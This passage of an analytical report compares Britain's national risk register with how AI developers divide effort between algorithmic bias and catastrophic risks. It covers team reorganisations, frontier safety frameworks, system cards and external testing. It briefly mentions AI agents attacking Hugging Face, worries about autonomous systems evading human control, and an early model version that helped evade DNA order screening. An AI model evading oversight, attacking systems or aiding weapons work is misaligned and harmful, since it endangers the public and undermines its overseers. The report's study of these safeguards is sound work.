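Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection avoids some of these problems by converting different kinds of damage, including deaths, into Swiss francs and adding them up. The total has no ceiling, so a pandemic scores far higher than a small outbreak. For deliberate attacks, the Swiss judge how plausible a scenario is instead of estimating how often it will happen, which avoids false precision but makes attacks harder to compare with accidents. Converting damage into francs also requires deciding what a death is worth. The British scale involves a similar judgement, since it treats about 1,000 deaths and several billion pounds of damage as equally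 bad, but the judgement is easier to overlook in a table of scores.

### Acute and chronic risks

British officials score only acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. Chronic risks, such as climate change, cause damage gradually. The government last included them in the register in 2020 and has since assessed them separately.

Chronic risks such as bias don't fit on the grid. Officials would have to estimate the chance that an automated system will unfairly reject a job applicant at least once in five years. That chance is practically 100%, which scores 5, the same as an event with a 30% chance of happening once. The likelihood scale can't record that something happens thousands of times a day. The impact scale would need a worst-case scenario with a beginning and an end, which hiring discrimination doesn't have.

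The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, therefore uses a different method. Officials chose 26 risks, gathered research on each, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another. They did not score likelihood or impact, so a reader can learn how AI might worsen fraud but not which of the two the government considers the greater danger.

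There are practical reasons for the separation. Emergency planners can stockpile medicine for a pandemic, but they can do little about a biased hiring tool, which calls for regulation and better software. But departments also have lighter duties for chronic risks. For an acute risk, a department must assess what could happen and plan a response. The mitigations in the chronic analysis are only examples, and the government warns that they "may not represent current government policy".

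### Where Britain has put AI since 2023

In the 2023 register, the government described AI as having implications "spanning chronic and acute" risks, and gave harmful misinformation and weaker economic competitiveness as examples. It used almost the same words in the 2025 edition, and also listed AI as a chronic risk.

The *Chronic Risks Analysis* has a four-page chapter on AI that covers both bias and catastrophic risks. It warns that biased training data can lead to unfair decisions, which could harm vulnerable groups most. It also covers disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material, cyber attacks, lost jobs and the use of frontier AI to design bioweapons. Officials wrote that they had concentrated on the most capable models, but they still included bias. Seven months later, the *International AI Safety Report* cited a similar focus as a reason to exclude it.

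The chapter does not mention loss of control, although British officials were aware of the subject. The House of Lords Library records that in October 2025 the head of MI5, the domestic security service, spoke publicly about autonomous systems that might evade human control. In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In his reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not promise to add them but said they were already in a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

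That register dates from 2023 and covers risks to national security, the economy and society. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told Parliament that it would start publishing the register in spring 2024. That December, in another ministerial reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, Vallance (2024) said only that the new government was considering how best to engage the public. More than a year later, Jarvis described the register's contents without pointing to a published version. The register may well be the most complete combined list of AI risks in Britain, but outsiders can't check how it ranks bias against loss of control, or whether anyone has to act on either.

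The 2026 edition came out on 14 July. Defence Online (2026) counted seven new risks, including cyber attacks on water and police systems and interference in democracy. None of the additions the government announced is about loss of control over AI. The government's guide to the new edition still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk, and mentions its acute effects mainly in connection with cyber attacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch. In a progress report published the same day, the UK government (2026) put AI under "longer term challenges" and mentioned jobs, deepfakes and social trust.

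| Document | Bias | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *National Risk Register 2025*, passage on AI | Not mentioned | Disinformation | Not mentioned |
| *Chronic Risks Analysis*, chapter on AI | Biased outputs and unfair decisions | Cyber attacks, fraud, bioweapons, abusive imagery | Not mentioned |
| Guide to the 2026 register | Not mentioned | Cyber attacks | Not mentioned |
| The science department's AI risk register | Unknown | Unknown in detail; covers national security | Included, according to Jarvis |

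A chronic risk can still influence emergency planning. Whenever officials update the register, the department that owns an acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, could make that risk worse. Emergency planning can cover AI misuse in this way. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* links AI to two acute risks, cyber attacks and CBRN attacks, so the departments that own those risks have to take AI into account.

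The same diagram links bias only to another chronic risk, the "disproportionate impact on vulnerable persons". Officials found that many other risks affect this one but that it has few direct effects of its own, and suggested that it may be where a chain of harm ends. For the people harmed, that is a reason to give it more attention. But the rule about updating acute risks relies on following chains that lead to an emergency, and this one doesn't. Officials can therefore list bias accurately without any step that requires a department to act on it.

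### Pandemic influenza and the limits of a high ranking

Britain's experience with Covid-19 is the best evidence on whether ranking a risk highly in a register leads to preparation. Long before 2020, officials described a pandemic as one of the most serious risks the country faced. One of the earlier assessments released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry described a scenario in which a new influenza virus caused symptoms in up to half the population and killed up to 750,000 people.

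The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, nevertheless found serious failures of preparation. According to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*, the report concluded that the UK had planned for the "wrong pandemic".

NHS Providers (2024), which represents hospitals and other health services, listed the flaws the Inquiry found in risk assessment. Officials had relied too much on a single scenario, influenza. They had planned to deal with the effects of a disease rather than to stop it from spreading. They had given too little thought to how one emergency can set off others, and to long-term risks and their effects on vulnerable people. They had also not linked risk assessment closely enough to the strategy and plans for dealing with those risks.

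The last flaw matters most for AI frameworks, because a better list would not have fixed it. Officials had identified the risk, ranked it highly and described it in detail, but the preparations were still inadequate.

The scenario may have contributed to the focus on effects. Planners who assume that half the population will fall ill will think about hospital beds and staff absences, and have less reason to ask how to find and isolate the first few hundred cases. People can easily start to treat a number chosen to make risks comparable as a forecast, and plan around it.

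Officials changed the headline numbers very little after Covid-19. An earlier influenza scenario published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry had up to 50% of people falling ill, up to 4% of those needing hospital care and up to 2.5% dying. The 2025 scenario uses the same three percentages. The rise from 750,000 deaths to 840,000 is what the formula gives if the population grows from 60 million to about 67 million:

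deaths = population × 50% × 2.5%

The changes are in the assumptions behind the numbers. Officials no longer base the main scenario on influenza alone and now consider variations such as a new coronavirus or a sexually transmitted infection. They also list contact tracing, rapid tests and border measures among the things the country would need. These changes affect what people prepare, so they are probably more useful than a more accurate death toll would have been.

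### The critics and the government's replies

In 2021, before the Inquiry reported, a House of Lords committee criticised the short time horizons in national risk assessment and the reliance on single scenarios. Short horizons discourage slow preparations. A risk that looks small over two years may still justify a laboratory that takes five years to build.

The government now looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, but still only two years ahead for attacks. It also updates its assessments more often, without waiting for a new edition, which suits a subject that changes as quickly as AI. But frequent updates don't extend the period the register covers. When an MP asked about climate tipping points, Jarvis (2025) replied in *Climate Change* that the register deals with events likely in the next two to five years, and that officials consider how longer-term trends might change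 them.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended moving away from a single reasonable worst-case scenario towards a wider range of scenarios. The government has partly done this by adding variations, but in July 2026 it still described its method as one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk.

The Inquiry and the UK government disagreed more clearly about who should be in charge. The Inquiry wanted to abolish lead departments for emergencies that affect the whole country and have the Cabinet Office lead instead. The government kept the lead departments, arguing that they have the expertise and the relationships with their sectors, but made the Cabinet Office joint leader. A company faces a similar problem when one team understands a risk but another controls the release. Joint leadership gives both a say, but it can leave each expecting the other to act.

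Since then, the government has held its largest ever pandemic exercise, and Defence Online reports spending of around £1 billion on health protection under a new pandemic strategy and £1.83 billion on a network of biosecurity centres. The register is hard to credit for this spending, because it had listed a pandemic for years and the spending came after Covid-19. The same doubt applies to the removal of Russian gas supplies from the 2026 register. Britain had reduced its dependence on Russian gas, as a good risk process would recommend, but the invasion of Ukraine had given it a strong reason to do so anyway.

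### What carries over to AI frameworks

AI developers could borrow several parts of the British method. To write a scenario, people have to say what they mean by a risk, which would help with a category as broad as NIST's "CBRN Information or Capabilities". British officials also draw lines around each point on the grid to show how uncertain they are. NIST's Profile has no equivalent. Reporting the chance of an attack as a range would be more honest than giving a single figure.

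The pandemic also shows the danger of preparing only for the chosen scenario. A company that tests only whether a novice can get pathogen advice from a chatbot may build good filters against that and miss an agent that orders the materials itself. Similarly, testing for hiring bias only by changing the names on applications could miss a tool that marks down applicants for gaps in employment, which would affect many mothers and disabled people.

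British officials also prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or power cuts. AI developers could similarly prepare to withdraw a released model quickly, tell customers and work out what went wrong, whether the model has discriminated or helped an attacker. They would still need different tests for these two harms before release.

The greatest difference is who has to act. A national register informs a government about dangers that mostly come from elsewhere, such as viruses, storms and hostile states, and the government is responsible for the response. Under an AI framework, a company is expected to restrain its own product. The company can prevent the risk by not releasing the model, whereas a government department cannot prevent a storm. The British register involves no release decision, so it offers no guidance on whether to release a model, which is the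 hardest question in an AI framework.

The incentives probably differ as well. A department that rates a risk highly strengthens its claim to money and staff, whereas a company that rates its own model as dangerous may have to delay it while competitors release theirs. Outside experts help the British system mainly by catching mistakes and groupthink. In an AI company they also have to catch wishful thinking, so they need access to the model and some independence from the people who want to sell it.

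British officials prepared badly for a danger they had ranked near the top of their risk register for years, even though they had no commercial motive to play it down. The public learned why because the government set up an inquiry that published the government's internal assessments. A company whose framework failed might face lawsuits or a regulator's questions, but in most countries nobody would have to publish the scenarios it had relied on.

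## Responsible-AI teams and frontier safety teams inside developers

Most large AI developers have separate teams for algorithmic bias and catastrophic risks. Responsible-AI teams deal with fairness, privacy and other present harms, such as bias in a hiring model. Frontier safety teams test the strongest models for catastrophic risks, such as giving advice on pathogens. Even if a framework covers both subjects, a team that finds a bad result has to persuade someone who can delay a release, and the two teams don't have equal access to that person.

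Companies usually publish who approves a release but rarely say how many people a team has or why they closed it, so the evidence on those points comes mostly from journalists, leaked recordings and former staff. People who have just lost their jobs may overstate what their team achieved, and a company spokesperson has an incentive to play down its closure. A team's closure also doesn't prove that its work ended, because companies often move the staff to other teams.

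### Microsoft and Meta move their ethics staff

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and Microsoft closed the team in March 2023, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The team's job had been to turn the company's AI principles into product decisions. One former employee said colleagues would read the principles but not know how they applied.

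The motive is unusually well documented because Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting after the October cuts. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer wanted OpenAI's newest models to reach customers "at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused. He also said the work was moving into individual product teams rather than ending.

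Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's internal rules. Microsoft said that over six years it had increased the number of people in that office and in product teams who were accountable for its principles. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, was more pessimistic. Both accounts can be accurate, because Microsoft's count may include product managers who spend one afternoon a month on fairness as well as specialists who work on nothing else.

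The team's last big project shows that it could recommend changes to a product but did not decide whether to launch it. In 2022 its members wrote a memo warning that people could use Bing Image Creator, a tool for making pictures, to copy living artists' styles. They proposed blocking artists' names from requests and setting up a marketplace to sell the artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither idea before launching the tool in test countries, while the company said it had modified the tool to address the memo.

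Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022 and split up its separate Responsible AI team in November 2023. The Responsible Innovation team had about two dozen engineers and ethics specialists, who had been raising possible harms with product teams since 2018. Fortune (2022) reported that Meta would reassign most of them without guaranteeing everyone a new job. Meta moved most of the Responsible AI team to generative AI and some members to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023), which relied on a report in The Information. Meta spokesperson Jon Carvill said the team's members would continue to support responsible-AI work across the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*.

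Michael Bennett, who leads responsible-AI work at Northeastern University, told TechTarget that Meta's team may not have contributed enough to revenue, or that the company may simply have wanted its members to do the same work elsewhere. The second explanation is plausible, because a fairness specialist who works beside the engineers can suggest changes before a design is fixed. But that specialist may then report to the manager whose product needs to be delayed.

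### Google moves fairness research into its main AI lab

Google's best-known dispute over AI ethics came in December 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, left after a disagreement about a paper critical of large language models. Platformer says Google fired her, but Google said at the time that it had accepted her resignation. Several other leaders in the department left afterwards.

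Wired reported in January 2024 that Google was splitting up its Responsible Innovation team, which had reviewed projects against the company's AI principles. In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that responsible-AI teams from Google Research would join Google DeepMind, the lab that builds the Gemini models. DeepMind already employed researchers on catastrophic risk, so the move brought both kinds of specialist into one organisation.

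Microsoft spread its ethics work across products, while Google moved its responsible-AI researchers closer to the people who train the underlying model. Google's move could matter for bias, which product teams often inherit from the model.

### OpenAI's safety teams

Developers have also reorganised teams that work on catastrophic risk. In mid-2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI folded the team into its wider research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2024). Leike wrote that the company had put products ahead of safety. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power.

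OpenAI also disbanded a policy team when its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. Meyer (2024) covered his departure in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*.

OpenAI made a larger change in July 2026, when Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026) reported this in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, citing Wired, and noted that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead once before in the previous two years. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head.

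An advantage of the merger is that a research leader can have safety tests built into training from the start, when changes are easy to make. But the same leader is also responsible for producing a strong model on time.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom it now called head of safety. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that nobody disputed the arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are each responsible for one subject. The remaining dispute is whether those people still form a team. The answer matters for risks that cross subjects, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face weeks earlier, because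 someone has to notice when a security failure is also a failure of control.

OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in the same month. A person familiar with the job told the Financial Times that Bakalar had been the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI did not plan to replace her directly (Ramesh, 2026, *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure*). OpenAI replied that ethics did not belong to a single person or team, much as Microsoft had argued in 2023. Bakalar had worked on model development, relations between people and AI, and machine consciousness, so her departure gives little information about who tests OpenAI's models for hiring bias.

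David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Those reports are among the few documents in which a developer reports results on both bias and weapons. Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI companies to copy the layers of backup that nuclear power plants use to keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

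According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. The company also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. In the same week, it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed OpenAI's own safety tests. Failing these tests can evidently stop a launch, though Robinson's complaint about haste may still be right.

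### What responsible-AI staff told interviewers

Interviews help explain why ethics teams so often gave advice that others could ignore. Rakova, Yang, Cramer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Many described employers that reacted to bad press or pressure from regulators instead of looking for problems early. Some did responsible-AI work on top of their official jobs.

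For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues interviewed 25 people and found three main obstacles to ethics work. Employers put product launches first. They rewarded progress on numerical targets, which suited this work badly, and they reorganised so often that staff lost the contacts and knowledge they relied on. As a result, raising a concern became a personal risk, particularly for people from marginalised groups.

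The point about numbers applies less to algorithmic bias, where staff can measure a gap but usually have no set limit for deciding whether it is acceptable. By 2026, the point about reorganisations applied to OpenAI's safety researchers at least as well as to the ethics staff in the study.

These studies used small samples of people who had chosen to work on ethics and to talk about it, so they can't show how common the problems were. They also mostly predate today's frontier safety teams. Public evidence from those teams' staff is largely resignation statements, which leave out everyone who was content to stay.

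### Who owns each risk, and who can delay a release

Company documents show more clearly who has formal authority. The table is based on the governance documents that four developers had in force in 2025, and it includes OpenAI's 2026 changes.

| Developer | Bias and other present harms | Catastrophic risks | Release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Several research teams; no single owner of ethics | Subject leads who report to the head of safety | Company leadership, on advice from an internal safety group; a board committee can delay a launch |
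| Anthropic | Societal impacts and safeguards teams | Responsible Scaling Officer, supported by specialist testers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google | Responsible-AI and trust-and-safety teams; a Responsibility and Safety Council | Frontier safety researchers; an AGI Safety Council | Senior councils review the response when a model reaches a warning level |
| Microsoft | Product teams, under rules from the Office of Responsible AI | Specialist testers, within the same governance programme | Executives in charge of AI governance |

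Reporting lines for bias are harder to identify than those for weapons. Anthropic, for example, has a named officer for catastrophic risk who must approve relevant decisions to train or deploy a model, but it has no equivalent officer for discrimination. OpenAI's board committee has broad power to delay a launch over safety concerns, which could in principle include bias, but the company's published thresholds cover only biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement risks.

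Google separates the two kinds of team less completely. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against the company's AI principles, which include avoiding unfair bias, and is also one of the bodies that can review a response to a dangerous capability. The same senior people may therefore see results on both bias and dangerous capabilities.

### One governance process at Microsoft, separate policies at Anthropic

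Microsoft comes closest to a single process for both algorithmic bias and catastrophic risks. Its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook published in 2022, requires product teams to assess the impact of each system. A tool that could affect someone's job prospects also goes to the Office of Responsible AI for a closer review. In 2025 Microsoft added a Frontier Governance Framework to address risks from weapons, cyber attacks and advanced autonomy, and gave the final decision on deployment to the executives who already ran its AI governance.

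Microsoft still handles unresolved fairness problems and catastrophic risks differently. Under the Standard, a product team sets a maximum performance gap between groups and tells customers about any gap that remains above it, so a speech-recognition tool that misses its fairness target could go on sale with a warning. Under the frontier framework, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, such as a model giving too much help with a pathogen.

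However, Microsoft has used the Standard to withdraw features as well as to issue warnings. In 2022 it announced that it would retire those that guessed people's emotions, gender and age from their faces, partly because such guesses could expose people to stereotyping and discrimination. This shows that a process built for present harms can change a product when senior staff support it, even if no catastrophic risk is involved.

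Anthropic addresses catastrophic risks and discrimination in separate policies. Its Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic risks and sets out the safeguards the company needs before it deploys a more capable model. Its Usage Policy covers discrimination and abusive content. Customers who use Claude, Anthropic's model, for advice or decisions about employment must have a qualified person review the output and disclose that AI was involved.

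Anthropic has thus given much of the work on hiring bias to its customers. Someone who checks one application at a time will rarely notice a pattern of bias, which is also a problem with Colorado's human reviews. Anthropic's own researchers could find the pattern by testing the model, but the policy that governs releases doesn't specify what should happen if they do.

### The case for separate teams

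Testing for bias and testing for biological risk require different experts, and a manager who understands only one may make poor funding decisions about the other.

Secrecy is a stronger reason to keep the teams separate. A fairness team benefits from publishing its test questions, because outsiders can then repeat the test and criticise the method. A list of pathogen questions with correct answers could help an attacker, so a company has to restrict who sees it. In the extreme case of nuclear weapons, Anthropic relied on the US government's nuclear security agency for testing because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. A combined team would have to either vet all its fairness researchers or withhold this material from them.

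The two kinds of work also follow different timetables. Staff must test a model for dangerous capabilities before release and, if it might escape or attack other systems, before colleagues use it internally. Much of the evidence on bias comes later, for example after customers have built hiring tools with the model and people have applied for jobs through them. A team responsible for both could easily spend the weeks before every launch testing for weapons risks, then move on to the next model before the evidence on bias arrives.

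### The case against

Responsible-AI and frontier safety teams need overlapping skills. Fortune (2024) reported that researchers working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had developed methods that keep models from using racist language or giving instructions for bioweapons. The same training can serve both purposes. Both teams also need people who can write test prompts, grade answers and look for ways around safeguards, so they duplicate work if they build these tools separately.

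The two teams can also invalidate each other's work. If the frontier team retrains the model to refuse more biology questions after the fairness team has finished its tests, the fairness results apply to a version that the company will never release. Someone has to decide which tests to repeat, and perhaps neither team has the authority to do so.

Both teams miss some harms. For example, a filter against biological misuse might wrongly block 1% of harmless questions in English and 4% in Spanish. The frontier team measures how many dangerous requests get past the filter, and the fairness team tests hiring and lending, so both could report good results while Spanish-speaking students and doctors get worse service.

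The most serious objection to separate teams is their unequal authority, though merging them would not necessarily fix that. Microsoft has one governance process and still attaches a firmer consequence to weapons than to unequal performance. A fairness specialist in a merged team could find a large performance gap a week before launch and still have no agreed limit to cite. Separate teams could work well if the same executives received both teams' results on the final version of the model and had to act on either. Google and Microsoft already have bodies that could do this, but neither has published a level of bias at which those bodies must stop a release.

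## How developers divide their effort between bias and catastrophic risks

No major AI developer seems to publish a safety budget broken down by risk. OpenAI came closest in 2023, when it promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling very capable systems, and it reportedly delivered far less. Anyone studying how companies divide their effort has to infer it from their safety policies, test reports, research papers and what they ask outside assessors to examine.

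Page counts are a poor substitute for a budget. Suppose 20 people at a company correct how its models treat different dialects and ethnic groups, and they report their results in three pages. Four biologists test whether the models give dangerous advice on pathogens, and they write 16 pages. A reader comparing page counts would conclude that the company puts more effort into pathogens, although five times as many people work on bias. Published documents are better evidence of which risks a company has promised to act on than of how it divides its effort.

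### Frontier safety frameworks leave bias to other policies

Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with a frontier safety framework in November 2025, after the number more than doubled that year. These frameworks are policies on testing the strongest models for catastrophic risks and acting on the results. The table compares five of them, using the 2025 versions for Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

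| Developer | Risks in the framework | Where the company mainly deals with bias |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Usage Policy, with some tests in system cards |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber attacks; AI self-improvement | Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Google's AI principles and product policies |
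| Meta | Cyber attacks; chemical and biological weapons | Model training and product teams |
| Microsoft | CBRN; cyber attacks; advanced autonomy | Responsible AI Standard |

Companies' policies on catastrophic risks predictably leave out bias. It matters more that their policies on bias are generally less firm.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic applied two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

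Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, so it adds real-time filters, controls on who is exempt from them, rewards for people who report ways around them, and protection against theft of the model. None of the five companies has published a similar rule for bias, such as a maximum gap in shortlisting rates and a list of safeguards to apply when a model exceeds it. Microsoft's fairness targets are the closest, but missing them doesn't block a sale.

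### Catastrophic risks get firmer promises, but not firm ones

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

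This is partly because AI risk management is young, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. But a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could do much better without inventing anything. The gap between the median company and the best existing commitments combined was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined score was 75%.

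Some of the low scores concern the most important decisions. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most used phrases like "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. For safeguards against loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

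Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already named. A company that checks only a preset list of risks, such as weapons and hacking, will miss discrimination as well as unknown catastrophes. The open-ended search for risks in the EU Code of Practice was meant to correct this.

SaferAI's staff scored companies on what they had promised, which may differ from what they do. The scores, including Anthropic's 34%, reflect whether a commitment was present more than how good it was, and they don't measure the share of risk a company controls. The criteria come from an ideal framework that SaferAI's own researchers had proposed earlier the same year.

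Even so, the study gives reason for caution about adding discrimination to companies' frameworks. Most of the frameworks leave limits undefined and pauses optional, and the same would be true for discrimination.

### What two developers put in their system cards

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, results and safeguards. It is the closest thing to a public record of what the developer tested before releasing the model.

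The Fable 5.1 card, published on 1 September 2026, also covers Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. The table below divides the card's contents list by subject. A subject's pages run from its heading to the page before the next subject, so each page count could be off by about one. A test counts if it measures the model's abilities or behaviour and has its own heading or its own entry in Anthropic's list of evaluations. The table excludes tests of the filters around the model.

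| Subject | Pages | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bias between groups of people | 3 | 1 |
| Political slant and election integrity | 4 | 2 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 16 | 7 |
| Cyber attacks | 14 | 4 |
| Loss of control | 61 | At least 5 |

The three catastrophic risks take up 91 of the 195 pages between the start of the introduction and the appendix, or nearly half. Bias between groups takes up about 1.5%, and model welfare takes up 27 pages. The figure for loss of control is too high because it includes all of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which partly covers ordinary faults such as false answers. Even half the loss of control figure would be ten times the number of pages on bias.

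The only test of bias between groups is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which academic researchers published in 2022. Each item is a short story about two people from different groups, followed by a question such as which of them is bad with computers. In half of the items, the story does not contain the answer, so the model should say it cannot tell, but a biased model picks the person who fits the stereotype. In the other half, the story gives the answer, and the test measures whether a stereotype leads the model to ignore it.

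BBQ is inexpensive to run and anyone can repeat it, but it differs from most situations in which this kind of bias could do harm. A model could learn to answer "cannot tell" whenever a story is ambiguous. The same model could still rank applicants from one group slightly lower when an employer uses it to choose which of 500 people to interview, because a ranking has no "cannot tell" option.

Anthropic gathered several kinds of evidence on biological risk. Experts in biological and chemical defence tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model and scored its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, teams of general microbiologists did almost as well as teams with plant-disease specialists, and the graders could not reliably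 tell their work apart. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

On an automated test of virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.221. Anthropic plans to drop another automated test, which measures whether the model can get around the screening used by DNA suppliers, because a design that scores well may not work.

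These exercises require far more labour than a multiple-choice test such as BBQ, which a computer can run without participants. For the next model, Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported two scenarios with 16 participants each and a limit of 16 hours, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If everyone used the full time, the total would be 512 hours, or about 13 working weeks for one person, not counting grading.

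OpenAI's cards have a similar emphasis. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 51 pages on alignment and monitoring the model's reasoning. In the 70 pages before the chapter on catastrophic capabilities, no heading mentions bias, fairness or discrimination. OpenAI may have tested for bias under another heading. It did test how the model handles hateful requests that combine text and images, but that does not test for unequal treatment.

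The November system card for GPT-6.2 had 16 pages on biology, going by the page range in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). Anthropic's total was also 16. One of the tests used 21 unpublished results from seven academics to see whether the model could predict the outcomes of biological experiments. A fairness researcher could run a similar test with unpublished hiring records, so that no model could have seen the answers in training.

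Page counts are a weak measure of quality. Biological risk may need more pages because no single test is conclusive, whereas one table can show a gap between two groups. System cards also serve partly as compliance documents. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers California's frontier AI law and the EU Code, which concentrate on catastrophic risks.

### Could a bias result have held back a release?

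Neither company's published thresholds would have required delaying a model over an alarming bias result, although senior executives could still have chosen to do so. The bias tests in Anthropic's card appear in a separate chapter on ordinary safeguards.

Results on other present harms suggest how companies would probably react. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 although it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models. The company noted that adding safety instructions to the model's system prompt on its own website improved the results. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the company had dealt with weaknesses on self-harm and child safety in much the same way in June and left fixes in training to later models.

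This is a reasonable way to treat a small decline, but it protects only people who use a product with the added instructions. A company that builds a hiring tool directly on the model would normally write its own instructions.

Crossing a catastrophic threshold does not necessarily stop a release either. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra the same day it rated the model "Critical" for hacking and "High" for biology and self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The ratings determine which safeguards the model needs. The safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model with the Critical rating, included encrypting copies of the model, monitoring all of its work with tools, and requiring it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work that did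 not comply.

The thresholds also leave much to judgement. Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model had crossed CB-1. Mowshowitz, who reviews most of these cards, agreed that Fable 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had never made clear what higher numbers would have changed its mind. He described the process as gathering a lot of data, then deciding by feel.

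Biology teams have plenty of evidence and a set consequence for their verdict, but no agreed way to reach that verdict from the evidence. Bias has almost the opposite problem, because a verdict would be easy to define but companies have not attached a consequence to it.

### What companies ask outsiders to examine

External testing is a useful check on these impressions because a company has to decide which results it wants someone else to verify. The Fable 5.1 card has headings for external testing of cyber safeguards and of the model's ability to do AI research, but no such heading under bias. Anthropic names at least six outside organisations that helped build or run its biology tests, including Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. OpenAI brought in Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research to examine GPT-6 Astra's alignment.

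SecureBio also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it received the model on 26 October 2026, including a version without biological safeguards, and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. It found that an early version, with the outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading DNA order screening. OpenAI responded with a new version that refused every such request, and released the model on 17 November.

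Versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout, which makes the finding less alarming. But OpenAI still repaired a second layer of protection within weeks because an outsider had found a flaw in it. There is no comparable public account of an outside fairness team that received a frontier model before release, found a gap between groups and got the developer to retrain it.

In autumn 2026 both companies went further and invited assessors to work inside them. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees' access. OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire build tools for studying how models behave and what happens inside them, which could in principle reveal bias. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced an embedded assessor that specialises in discrimination.

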